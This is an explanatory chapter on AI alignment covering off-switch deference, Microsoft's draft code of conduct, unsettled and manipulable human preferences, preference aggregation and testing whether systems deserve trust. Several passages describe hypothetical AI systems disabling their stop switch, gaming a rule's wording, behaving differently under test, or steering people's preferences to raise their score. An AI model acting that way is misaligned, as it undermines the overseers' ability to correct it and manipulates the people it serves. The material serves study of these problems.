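The philosopher Sven Neth has questioned whether the off-switch result holds as widely as it appears to. The proof depends on the rule that free information never hurts on average. That rule applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which not every machine does.

A machine might judge each option by its worst possible result. A fallible superintendent could approve a bad change, so the worst result of waiting for approval is −20, the same as for publishing. The machine would drop the change, although waiting is worth 4.6 on average. This is harmless when stopping is safe. But if the machine is driving a bus on a motorway, the worst result of stopping might be −50, compared with −20 for driving on. A passenger might press the stop switch at the wrong moment, and the machine would therefore disable it.

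A defender could answer that designers should build machines that do maximise expected utility. That is reasonable advice for a program with explicit probabilities, like the timetable learner. A language model has no list of hypotheses and probabilities that a designer can inspect, so it is hard to establish whether the proof applies to it.

### Deference as a rule

Designers can instead require a machine to defer regardless of what it believes. Microsoft's AI division took this approach in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which it published on 14 September 2026 for six weeks of public comment. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, an article in THE Journal, reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

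Yang (2026), in *微软 AI 行为准则*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, describes a draft Microsoft AI code of conduct. Under the draft, models must not resist interruption or correction, widen their own tasks, or pursue goals that people did not give them. The draft treats AI as a tool and opposes training models to imitate consciousness or seek legal rights. It also says that AI should improve people's judgement and ability to act without making them dependent.

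Suppose the district asks a timetabling program to save $1 million without moving any school by more than an hour, but no timetable does both. The program has to fail the task and report that it can't be done. It may not move one school by 70 minutes, even if it is sure that the district would be pleased with the result.

The main advantage of a rule is that it doesn't depend on the program's beliefs. Suppose the rule requires the program to show every change to the fallible superintendent and accept the answer. When the program is justifiably 95 per cent sure, the rule loses 0.05 per decision. When the program is 95 per cent sure but should be only 60 per cent sure, the rule gains 6.6. The rule therefore does more good than harm if more than about one in 130 of these confident judgements is overconfident by that much.

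The losses from the rule grow as the program gets better. If the program is rightly 99.9 per cent sure, deferring loses about 0.98 per decision, nearly all of it from good changes that the superintendent wrongly blocks. The rule would then be worthwhile only if about 13 per cent of such judgements were badly wrong. According to Yang, Microsoft is willing to accept losses of this kind, giving up some of its models' generality, autonomy or capability for safety and control. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, said development could go more slowly if necessary.

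A rule also applies when the person is wrong or malicious. A disgruntled official could halt a sound timetable the night before term, and the program would have to comply. Microsoft's draft does limit obedience, with rules on weapons capable of mass harm, child safety and large-scale manipulation that neither users nor the businesses deploying a model can override. Accepting a stop is usually less dangerous than following an instruction, because an idle machine does little harm. But stopping can be dangerous too, as the bus on the motorway shows, so designers need to define a safe way to stop for each task.

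Getting a machine to follow the rule is harder. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to modify an agent's utility function so that the agent would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that, at best, this made the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. An indifferent agent has no reason to keep its switch working, so even a slight advantage from disabling it could lead the agent to do so.

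A machine might also obey the wording of a rule and defeat its purpose. A program that must accept a veto could present its plan just before a holiday, when nobody has time to read it. By contrast, a program that defers because it is unsure gains by explaining its plan well and early, since a better-informed veto is worth more to it. Reducing the superintendent's error rate from one in ten to zero raises the value of deferring from 4.6 to 6.

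| Situation | Deference from uncertainty | Deference by rule |
|---|---|---|
| The person sometimes errs | The machine stops deferring once it is confident enough | The machine accepts the errors |
| The machine's beliefs are wrong | It may ignore a correct objection | It still stops |
| The machine has a competing goal | It has no reason to defer | It stops only if training made the rule stronger than the goal |
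| Nobody has noticed a problem | It has a reason to ask | It carries on, unless another rule tells it to ask |
| Someone misuses the switch | It can give their decision less weight | It stops anyway |

Fixed rules and deference based on uncertainty work best together. A district could require its program to stop whenever an authorised official tells it to, whatever the program has calculated, and to wait for approval before publishing anything. Within those rules, the program could use its uncertainty to decide which doubts to raise and how much to explain. The stopping mechanism can be small enough to check on its own, whereas deference based on uncertainty works only if the starting probabilities, the hypotheses and the choice model are all roughly right.

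Whether a written rule produces this behaviour in a language model depends on training. At publication, Microsoft had not used the draft to train any model, and planned to revise it by the end of 2026 to guide models from 2027 onwards. The draft therefore shows how the company wants its models to behave, but provides no evidence yet that they will.

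## When preferences are unsettled, changing or in conflict

Questions, demonstrations and vetoes work only if people have preferences to convey, as they usually do for familiar decisions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that people buying groceries or planning a trip often know how to weigh quality against cost, or time against comfort. Setting new school hours for a whole city is less familiar. A superintendent may form an opinion only when asked, have no opinion about some trade-offs, change their mind, or disagree with the families.

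### Preferences that depend on the question

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked students to choose between two bets. One was fairly safe, such as a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. These two bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

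People who prefer a safe bet to a long shot should ask at least as much to sell the safe bet. But Lichtenstein and Slovic found that 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. They later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. They proposed that people think mostly about the chance of winning when they choose, but start from the size of the prize when they set a price.

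This inconsistency can cost people money. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet to the long shot but values the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $5. A trader could sell them the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $4. The person would have agreed to every step and ended up $1 poorer with no bet.

The form of a question can affect the answer, which matters for a learner that relies on comparisons. If a superintendent says that timetable A is better than C, that implies that w, the weight on savings, is above 0.5. In a swing-weighting exercise, the same superintendent might give savings a weight of only 0.3, which would make C the best timetable. If comparisons themselves draw attention to savings, asking for more comparisons won't help, just as it wouldn't with someone who favours whichever timetable comes first.

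Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of similar evidence and conclude that asking about preferences also influences them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the probabilities are identical. People also often come to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A learner that starts by asking "A or C?" may therefore help create the preference it records.

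A person's preference between two options can also depend on what other options are available. The usual choice model rules this out by assuming that adding a third option leaves the relative odds of choosing the first two unchanged. Stanford's online textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the example of a reviewer who thinks less of one paper after reading an exceptional one. It warns that ignoring such effects can disadvantage people whose answers depend heavily on circumstances, such as overworked reviewers.

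The form of a question always affects the answer, but the district can choose a form that resembles the real decision and check the answer with another. If the two answers agree, the district can be more confident in the weight. If they disagree, the learner should show the superintendent both answers and what each implies, and ask the superintendent to reconsider. The revised answer may reflect a new preference, but the superintendent will have given it knowing about the conflict. When many people answer, the district should also vary the order and wording of the questions, so that the same quirk doesn't push everyone in the same direction.

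### Preferences that leave a question open

Sometimes people have no preference to report, even after careful thought. This is different from being indifferent. If the superintendent were indifferent between A and C, an extra $1,000 of savings would make A the better choice. If they can't compare the savings with the disruption, another $1,000 won't settle the choice.

A range of weights can represent this, but a utility function can't, because it gives every timetable a number and so ranks every pair. Suppose the superintendent is sure only that w lies between 0.45 and 0.7. B is better than C at every weight in that range, so the learner can discard C. But A is better than B only if w is above 0.6, so the choice between them remains open. A learner that used the midpoint, 0.575, would recommend B as if the superintendent had already decided.

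*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether language models notice when a person's known preferences don't settle a question. Some questions gave a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles they would prefer. Suppose someone ranks an apple above bread, bread above cheese, and cheese above dates. They should prefer the apple and cheese to the bread and dates, because they rank the apple above the bread and the cheese above the dates. But the ranking doesn't settle whether they would prefer the apple and dates to the bread and cheese.

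The four models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, all released in 2025. In almost every open case, they chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it had one item and the other had 20. They rarely said they were making an assumption, and counting the answers that did say so as correct barely changed the results.

Other questions listed comparisons and asked whether one item ranked above another, which requires looking for a chain such as A over B and B over C. Claude and Gemini often gave an answer when no chain existed, in some cases by counting how many others each item beat. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss instead stopped searching too early and called a question open when a chain did exist. An agent that often says it doesn't know is therefore not necessarily better at recognising what it doesn't know.

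Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped on some tasks. On the questions about chains, it helped Gemini but led Claude to choose that answer even when the preferences settled the question. Letting the models write code removed their errors on long lists, but they got every open question about bundles wrong because they wrote their assumption into the program.

An agent that guesses at a user's unstated preferences can also spend the user's money on those guesses. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked models to choose between 240 pairs of hotel rooms for a user they knew nothing about. The choices generally implied a greater willingness to pay for extras than an earlier hotel study had found among people. Telling the models that the user was a student on a budget lowered the implied amount, and describing a business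 trip raised it. The instructions required a choice, so the experiment shows what the models assume when they can't ask about preferences, but not whether they would ask if they could.

When the stated preferences leave a question open, an agent should:

1. work out everything they do settle, including through chains of comparisons;
2. discard any option that is worse than another however the person might fill the gap;
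3. ask about the gap if the remaining options differ enough to matter;
4. let the person choose if they can't state a general preference, and show them how the options differ;
5. pick an option that is easy to reverse if nobody can answer in time, and state the assumption.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly describe a good assistant as one that helps people make an informed choice between options that are hard to compare, without pretending to know which is best. For structured preferences, programmers can also write a separate check that returns "yes", "no" or "open", instead of leaving the language model to decide whether a gap exists. Hosseini and colleagues point out that efficient methods exist for every question they asked.

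### Preferences that emerge or change during the task

*ACCORD* (2026) tests how well AI agents handle preferences they can't just collect at the start. The agents help simulated users with 100 shopping and 100 travel tasks. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for how fully Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models tested, satisfied each kind of preference when given a standard prompt.

| Preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
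|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated | A shoe size the user forgot to mention | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | Few layovers, if possible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible | A colour that is out of stock | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | A feature the user wants only after hearing of it | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Flexible preferences score high partly because an agent gets some credit even when it fails to satisfy one. For an impossible preference, the agent has to explain the problem and find out what the user would accept instead. *ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind for every model in both settings, but in travel, impossible preferences scored lower in six of the ten combinations of model and prompt. The shopping tasks contained only about 35 triggered preferences in total.

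At its best, Claude satisfied every preference in only 29 per cent of shopping tasks and 21 per cent of travel tasks. With the standard prompt, it took 23 actions per shopping task on average but sent the user only about two messages. Another prompt made the agents decide before each action whether to raise a doubt with the user, but this didn't consistently help. It led Llama 3.1, an older Meta model, to ask so many questions that the model completed only 22.5 per cent of its travel tasks, down from 95.7 per cent. Newer agents may do better.

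Direct questions can't uncover a triggered preference, because the user doesn't form it until the agent mentions the relevant feature. A timetabling assistant should therefore point out important consequences that nobody has asked about, such as a primary school finishing long before the secondary school its pupils' older siblings attend.

Salespeople may mention a feature to make people want it. In *ACCORD*, an agent scores higher if a runner gets shoes with a carbon-fibre plate, even if the runner began to want the plate only when the agent mentioned it. The score can't show whether the agent helped the runner recognise a need or created a new one.

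### When the machine changes what people want

A program that controls how people see their options can raise its score by changing their preferences. Suppose the superintendent's weight is 0.5 and B is the best timetable, with a utility of 0.6. The program starts every session with alarming budget forecasts, and the weight rises to 0.9. A is now the best timetable, with a utility of 0.9. The program's score has risen by half, although no timetable has improved. The superintendent has ended up with a worse timetable by their original weight, which gives A a utility of only 0.5.

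Stories about exhausted families could have the same effect by pushing the weight down to 0.1, since C would then be worth 0.9. The best available utility is lowest when w is between 0.4 and 0.6 and rises towards either extreme. A program that maximises satisfaction as measured afterwards therefore scores higher if it makes people care about only one thing. If training rewards satisfaction, it will also reward any presentation that makes people easier to satisfy, even if nobody intends this.

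Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model decisions in which each action can change both the world and the person's preferences. In one example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first showing, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100. Ten showings total 800 if the system scores each one by Bob's preferences at the time, but −1,000 if it scores them all by his original preferences.

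Making the system plan less far ahead is an unreliable solution. It would stop the system from accepting an early loss to win Bob over, but it would encourage clickbait, which attracts users immediately but loses their trust later. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count.

| Judge the machine's actions by | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
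| Their preferences at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the machine influenced them |
| Their preferences at the start | Can stop them from changing their mind |
| The preferences they would have developed without the machine | Gives up on helping them develop better ones |
| Their preferences at each moment, with a ban on influence | May leave the machine almost nothing to do |
| Their reaction to the next action only | Allows clickbait and limits what the machine can do |
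| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Requires somebody to choose that set |
| All the preferences they could come to have, acting only if none of them would favour inaction | May allow only inaction |

Choosing between a person's earlier and later preferences is a value judgement. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order a burger. Following her earlier instruction respects her plan for herself, while ordering the burger respects her freedom to change it. More data about Alice wouldn't settle the matter, because the problem remains even when the machine knows all of a person's possible preferences and exactly how they change, as Carroll and colleagues assume.

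The scores alone don't show whether an influence was good or bad either. If the example were about piano practice, which Bob hated at first and came to love, many people would approve of the same pattern of scores. Whether the influence was good depends on what changed Bob's mind and whether he had good reasons to change it, and the scores contain neither.

Keeping the original preferences fixed isn't neutral. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises current training methods for fitting a model to a snapshot of preferences while people and the world continue to change. But measuring preferences again doesn't show whether the machine has influenced them, because someone it had converted to believing conspiracy theories would sincerely ask for more of them.

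A district can still take some precautions. It can record the superintendent's weight before the program presents anything, and avoid rewarding the program for satisfaction measured afterwards. It can show half the school board the budget forecasts first and the other half the effects on families first. The difference between the two halves' average weights is then an estimate of how much the order influenced them. Officials whose weights have changed should see the opposing case and say whether they still endorse the change. Kanwal and Tran likewise argue that people should be able to endorse, on reflection, any change in their preferences that an AI system helps cause.

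Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which show that these incentives can exist but not how often they affect people. They cite clickbait and chatbot flattery as signs that the problem already occurs in practice.

### When people disagree

Even if everyone has complete and stable preferences, a computer may be unable to combine them into one ranking. Suppose three people rank the timetables as follows.

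| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget officer | A | B | C |
| Parent | B | C | A |
| Bus driver | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever timetable the district picks, a majority would rather have another one. If the district holds a vote between two timetables and then a vote between the winner and the third, the order decides the result. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, A wins if it is between B and C, and B wins if it is between A and C.

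This cycle can't occur if everyone cares only about savings and stability, as the formula assumes. B always scores 0.6, and A and C can't both score more than that, so nobody would rank B last. The driver must care about something else, such as a gap between shifts that only B would create. If the model left out that concern, the calculation would show no cycle, but the driver would still object.

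Adding up utilities doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose each person's first choice is worth 1 to them, their second 0.6 and their third 0. Each timetable then totals 1.6. If the parent counts twice, B wins with 2.6. Counting the officer twice makes A win, and counting the driver twice makes C win. The computer can calculate the result for any set of weights, but somebody has to decide how much each person counts.

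A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi is often used to support adding up utilities. Suppose the machine and all the people follow the rules of expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone else does. The machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that a fair judge should imagine being equally likely to be any of the people.

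Developers of language models sometimes combine preferences without choosing a rule for doing so. They often train a model on comparisons from many people as if one person had made them all. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, researchers have shown that this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for its place in each person's ranking. In the example, a Borda count would produce another three-way tie.

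*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) favours a more cautious method that keeps only the comparisons on which everyone agrees. The district could use it to discard a fourth timetable that all three people ranked below B. But the three people disagree about every pair among A, B and C, so the method can't choose between those timetables.

How much weight the district should give someone's answer also depends on why it is asking. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose judgements train an AI system. They may stand in for its designers, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the public. If the district asks drivers how long a route takes, it should give more weight to those who know the road. If it asks families how much disruption is acceptable, knowing the bus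 routes better is no reason to give one family's answer more weight than another's.

### Redrawing San Francisco's school zones

San Francisco's plan for new school zones shows how computation can help with such a disagreement. In December 2020 the school board approved a system in which families would choose among several schools in their own zone, but the board didn't set the zone boundaries. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo describe searching for possible maps by combining pieces of the city, the smallest being its roughly 6,000 census blocks.

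The district wanted each zone to have a similar racial mix, a similar share of poorer pupils and enough school places. No map could meet all the district's ideal requirements, which included exact racial balance, and the people involved could disagree about which to relax. So the researchers worked in rounds, revising the limits with district staff after seeing which maps were possible.

They then simulated which schools families would choose and where pupils would end up. Of the policies they compared, only those with six or seven zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the percentage of historically underserved pupils in those schools. A policy with 18 zones substantially increased the share of pupils assigned to a school within half a mile of home.

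This makes the district's choice between diversity and short journeys clearer, but does not provide a way to decide which matters more. Participation was also limited at this stage. District staff helped set the constraints, while the simulation represented families' wishes through a statistical model of their choices. The results are predictions for a policy the district planned to introduce in the 2026–27 school year.

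A conventional search program is also safer than a language model for checking whether any solution exists. Hosseini and colleagues separately tested language models on matching people with partners or houses, including some problems that had no solution of the kind requested. Allowing the models to say so helped them recognise these cases, but they also began to reject solvable problems. A district that relied on such an answer might give up a goal it could have achieved.

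### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from problems like these that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. They argue that people form preferences from deeper values and reasons, influenced by other people and their circumstances. A system that treats preferences as basic can't distinguish those formed through careful thought from those formed under pressure. It also needs some other standard to decide which preferences to serve when they conflict or change.

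"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow norms suited to their roles. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, which includes admitting uncertainty, respecting the user's values, letting those values develop without manipulation, and refusing to harm others. The paper also proposes that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate its norms.

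Training methods already work partly like this, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. People who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they personally want them, so their judgements are evidence about a standard.

People who could never agree on a way to compare everyone's interests may still agree on a norm, such as that a machine should not deceive them. Norms can also protect minorities. If most users would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, adding up their preferences would favour it, but a norm could let the copyright holders veto it.

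*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, makes the related argument that even coherent and legitimate preferences can harm a society. It recommends aligning AI with people's aspirations instead, such as wanting accurate answers rather than flattering ones. But an aspiration is arguably a preference formed after reflection, so the recommendation changes which preferences count rather than replacing preferences altogether.

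The best argument for keeping preferences is that norms leave too much undecided. A public timetabler could be honest, consult every school and spread disruption fairly, and still have to choose between A and B. The choice depends on how much disruption a given saving justifies, which is the preference the norms were supposed to replace. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences, but they treat this as separate from learning how to assist.

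People also disagree about norms. If the three people in the voting example ranked three rules for choosing a timetable instead of three timetables, the same cycle could appear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on a ranking of every outcome, and that a system could follow norms people would accept if they negotiated. It is plausible that people could agree more easily on norms for basic protections. Relying on a hypothetical negotiation is riskier, because the machine or its designers would have to predict what people would accept and could mistake their own view for an agreement.

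Preference-based methods can also improve decisions without a complete standard to work from. In *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, Pattison (2025) compares them to approaches to justice that start from existing harms instead of a picture of the ideal society. In a later article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Pattison argues that the methods' reliance on local comparisons and constant revision is a strength when people hold many different values. A school district can learn that families prefer one timetable to another, adopt it and correct it the next year, without first agreeing on a perfectly fair timetable. This works only if people harmed by a decision can make themselves heard, and in Boston many families objected only after the district had published the new hours.

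A system can use norms to constrain a program and preferences to set its trade-offs. The school board could adopt norms by public vote that require the program to disclose its assumptions, present the options without steering people, and never move a school by more than an hour without the consent of its families. These norms protect people whether or not their preferences are settled. The program still needs a trade-off weight within these limits, and the board has to decide whose views determine it.

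## Testing whether the system deserves trust

After a school board has decided whose views set the trade-off weight, it must check whether the program serves those views. For this it needs hard assurances, which Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, describe as structured evidence that a system meets its specification. They distinguish these from soft assurances, which are meant to influence how much users trust the system.

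Six checks can provide much of the evidence needed to judge whether the system deserves trust. They work best in order, because one fault can look like another. For example, if the program wrongly recommends timetable C to a superintendent whose weight on savings is 0.8, its arithmetic may be wrong, or it may have recorded the weight as 0.2.

### Is the record right?

The first check is to read the recorded preferences back as consequences. A weight of 0.8 on savings means that the superintendent would accept a fall of 0.4 in stability for a rise of 0.1 in savings. If the program had attached the 0.8 to stability by mistake, the superintendent would instead be accepting a fall of 0.4 in savings for a rise of 0.1 in stability. People are more likely to notice a reversed trade-off than a misplaced number.

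Testers should also check the limits. For example, a programmer might have entered "no school moves by more than an hour" as a limit on the average change across schools, so a tester should submit a timetable that moves one school by 70 minutes and see whether the program rejects it.

An accurate record can still hold a bad preference. The superintendent may have misjudged the weight, or may not have had a settled one.

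### Does it predict new choices?

To test whether the recorded preferences describe the person, the district can collect more comparisons than the learner needs and set some aside at random before teaching begins. The learner then predicts what the person chose in those comparisons. Nobody should use these choices to adjust the learner, because adjusting it until it passes amounts to teaching it the answers.

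Suppose the learner agrees with the superintendent on 45 of 50 held-out choices. The best estimate of its agreement is 90 per cent, but another 50 questions could easily give a different figure. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.9, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The interval runs from about 79 to 96 per cent, so the learner might disagree with the superintendent anywhere from one time in 25 to one in five. Even this range assumes that the 50 questions are a random sample of the choices the program will face.

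The district also needs to compare the 90 per cent with the score of a simple rule and with the best score a learner could expect. If the superintendent picked the cheaper timetable in 44 of the 50 questions, a rule that always chose the cheaper one would score 88 per cent. If the superintendent repeats only 90 per cent of their answers on another day, they are probably making random mistakes about 5 per cent of the time, so even a perfect learner would match only about 95 per cent of the answers.

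Counting agreements treats all errors as equally serious. A learner that makes five mistakes between near-equal timetables, losing 0.02 of utility each time, loses 0.1 in total. Another learner makes only one mistake and scores 98 per cent, but by choosing C for a superintendent whose weight is 0.8, it loses 0.6, six times as much as the first.

The test may miss rare errors. Suppose the program fails badly whenever a school has many pupils who use wheelchairs, and that one choice in a hundred involves such a school. The chance that 50 random questions include none of these cases is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. Even a score of 50 out of 50 would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 6 per cent. The program would have to answer about 3,000 questions without an error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it errs less than once in a thousand choices. *Towards Trustworthy Decision-Making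 in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2022) warns that high performance can lead people to trust a system blindly while it remains prone to errors.

No superintendent will answer 3,000 questions, so testers should write some specifically about the most serious cases and report those results separately. These questions can reveal a dangerous error, but not how often it would occur.

Random questions also resemble the ones used for teaching, so a harder test uses situations of a new kind. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) compares a robot's path with a person's in simulated environments the robot had never seen. It uses the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point on either path lies from the other path, so one bad swerve counts even if the rest of the route matches. The robot followed the human paths closely. For a school district, a similar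 test would hold out all the choices about one type of school.

If comparisons draw the superintendent's attention to savings, the held-out comparisons will have the same bias and the learner will pass the test anyway. A few real decisions from earlier years make a useful second test. Simulated stakeholders can't replace either test, since they have only the preferences researchers gave them.

### Is the computation right?

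The district can test the search on a problem small enough to solve completely. With ten schools there are 59,049 timetables, so a simple program can score them all and check whether the search finds the best one. For the full district, a separate program can at least check that the recommended timetable breaks no limits and that its score is correct.

Some tests work even when nobody knows which timetable is best. Adding a timetable that is worse than B on both goals should never change the recommendation, and raising w should never lead the program to a timetable with lower savings. If either happens, the program has a fault.

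None of these tests checks whether the inputs are correct. A program with perfect arithmetic will still recommend a poor timetable if its bus journey times are wrong.

### Would a slightly different weight change the decision?

Nobody knows a trade-off weight exactly, so the district should repeat the calculation with every weight that is plausible given the superintendent's answers. A stops being the best timetable if the weight falls below 0.6. An estimate of 0.62 is therefore much less secure than one of 0.8, because a drop of just over 0.02 would change the result.

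A recommendation that changes this easily may be a small mistake. If the true weight is 0.58, choosing A loses only 0.02 compared with B. But when the formula shows a near tie between two timetables that affect quite different families, officials should make the choice themselves.

Testers should vary the scores as well as the weights. If B's savings score were 0.7 instead of 0.6, A would be best only when w was above about 0.67. With many goals, testers should vary several numbers at once, because changes that don't affect the result separately can alter it together.

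A decision can survive all of this and still leave out something important, as Boston's plan left out disruption to families.

### Does a correction take effect?

Testers should practise correcting the system in a copy of it. An official changes a weight, adds a limit or orders a stop when the timetable is halfway through being published, and testers trace the change through to the bus depots. The program fails if it acknowledges the correction but sends out the old timetable, or if the old weight returns the following term. Testers should also time the process, since a correction that takes two days would come too late if it were made the night before term.

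The most informative drill is one in which the program is confident and wrong, because a program that defers only when it is uncertain will resist correction in that case. Passing the drill doesn't guarantee success in an emergency, when the right official may be unavailable or may not notice that anything is wrong.

### Does it recognise unfamiliar cases?

Israelsen and Ahmed note that people expect many systems to handle previously unseen data, although it is rarely obvious whether the data fits the designers' assumptions. The district can test its program by mixing unusual cases with ordinary ones. A bridge might be closed, two schools might share a building, or a parent might ask for the disruption to be spread fairly when the program has no measure of fairness. The program fails if it gives a confident recommendation in these cases instead of reporting that it can't handle them.

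Testers have to count false alarms as well as misses. Suppose a test contains 20 unusual cases and 200 ordinary ones. A program that flags 18 of the unusual cases and 10 of the ordinary ones is useful, but one that flags all 220 is not, even though it misses nothing. Testers can still only include surprises they have thought of.

### A short test that can certify agreement

Under strong assumptions, a few well-chosen questions can verify that a machine's values match a person's, rather than only estimate how closely they agree. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare such a test to a driving test for machines. They point out that assistance games are designed to bring a machine's values closer to a person's but provide no way to check whether this has happened.

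Their definition concerns results. A machine is aligned to within ε if, in every state,

value of the best possible behaviour − value of the machine's behaviour ≤ ε,

where the person's reward function determines both values. If ε is 0, the machine is exactly aligned. It doesn't need the same weights as the person, as long as everything it might choose is also best for them.

The three timetables show how the test works. Suppose the superintendent's weight is 0.8, so A is best, and the program uses some unknown weight v. Two conditions guarantee that it will choose A:

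- it prefers A to B, which requires v > 0.6;
- it prefers A to C, which requires v > 0.5.

Any weight above 0.6 is also above 0.5, so the second condition is redundant. Asking only "A or B?" is therefore enough to certify the program for this choice, without finding out what v is.

With more goals, each question divides the space of possible weights with a flat boundary, and the weights on the correct side of every boundary are safe. A computer can remove the redundant questions, leaving a short test that works for any machine that meets the assumptions. In one example, a robot crossed an island of white squares to reach a green goal while avoiding water. Two questions were enough: whether the robot preferred reaching the goal to crossing more white squares, and whether it preferred white squares to water.

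The preferences have to be strict. A program with v = 0.6 is indifferent between A and B, so it might choose either. A program that gives no weight to anything could choose A every time during a test and C afterwards. This is one reason observing actions can't certify exact alignment. As Brown and colleagues explain, a machine that acts correctly once might act differently the next time it is in the same state.

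The proof depends on three main assumptions:

- The machine is rational, so it always chooses what is best under its own reward function.
- That function is a weighted sum of features that the person and the machine share. The features themselves can be complicated.
- The tester can learn the machine's true weights, rewards, values or preferences, so its answers have to match the preferences it acts on.

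The certificate also covers only the situations in the test. If a new bus contract made timetable D (savings 0.8, stability 0.5) possible, a program with a weight of 0.65 would pass the original test and then wrongly choose D. Brown and colleagues prove that two queries can cover infinitely many environments that share the same states and rewards, but the tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the machine would do in it.

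In a driving simulation where the person's reward function was hidden, researchers collected preferences and generated a test from them. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every machine correctly, and one of these used only six of the 100 original questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the test was 72 per cent accurate. A short test can therefore work, but one built from people's inconsistent answers is much less reliable than the proof might suggest.

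### Avoiding collisions between aircraft

ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, shows what thorough testing of such a system involves. It advises pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. Its predecessor, TCAS, used many hand-written rules and assumed that pilots would respond in a particular way. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS advised one pilot to climb but the pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend.

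*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how ACAS X divides the work between people and a computer. People assign a large penalty to a near collision and smaller penalties to alerting the pilots, reversing earlier advice and demanding a steeper climb or descent. The computer then finds the advice with the lowest expected penalty through dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of a possible collision.

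Suppose that, one step before that moment, the chance of a near collision is 1 in 100 if the system gives no alert and 1 in 1,000 if it advises a climb. If the penalty is 1,000 for a near collision and 5 for an alert, the expected penalty is 10 for giving no alert and 1 + 5 = 6 for advising a climb. The computer records "climb" and a penalty of 6 for that situation, then uses the 6 to work out the best advice one step earlier. If the penalty for an alert were 20 instead, advising a climb would have an expected penalty of 21, and it would be better to give no alert.

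The real model may need up to 10 million situations, but the calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer. The result is a table that the aircraft checks every second. Some of its advice surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be better to delay an alert until it is clearer which will end up higher.

In the design of aircraft collision avoidance software, choosing the penalties took much longer than computing the advice. Lepird (2015), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, inferred people's priorities from their comparisons of whole designs. In a small trial, the starting weights were 0.990 for the near-collision rate and 0.010 for the alert rate, but an expert's comparisons implied weights of 0.508 and 0.492. The weights apply to progress towards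 a target for each rate, so nearly equal weights don't mean that an alert is as bad as a collision. A check of the record would have missed the mismatch between the original weights and the expert's choices.

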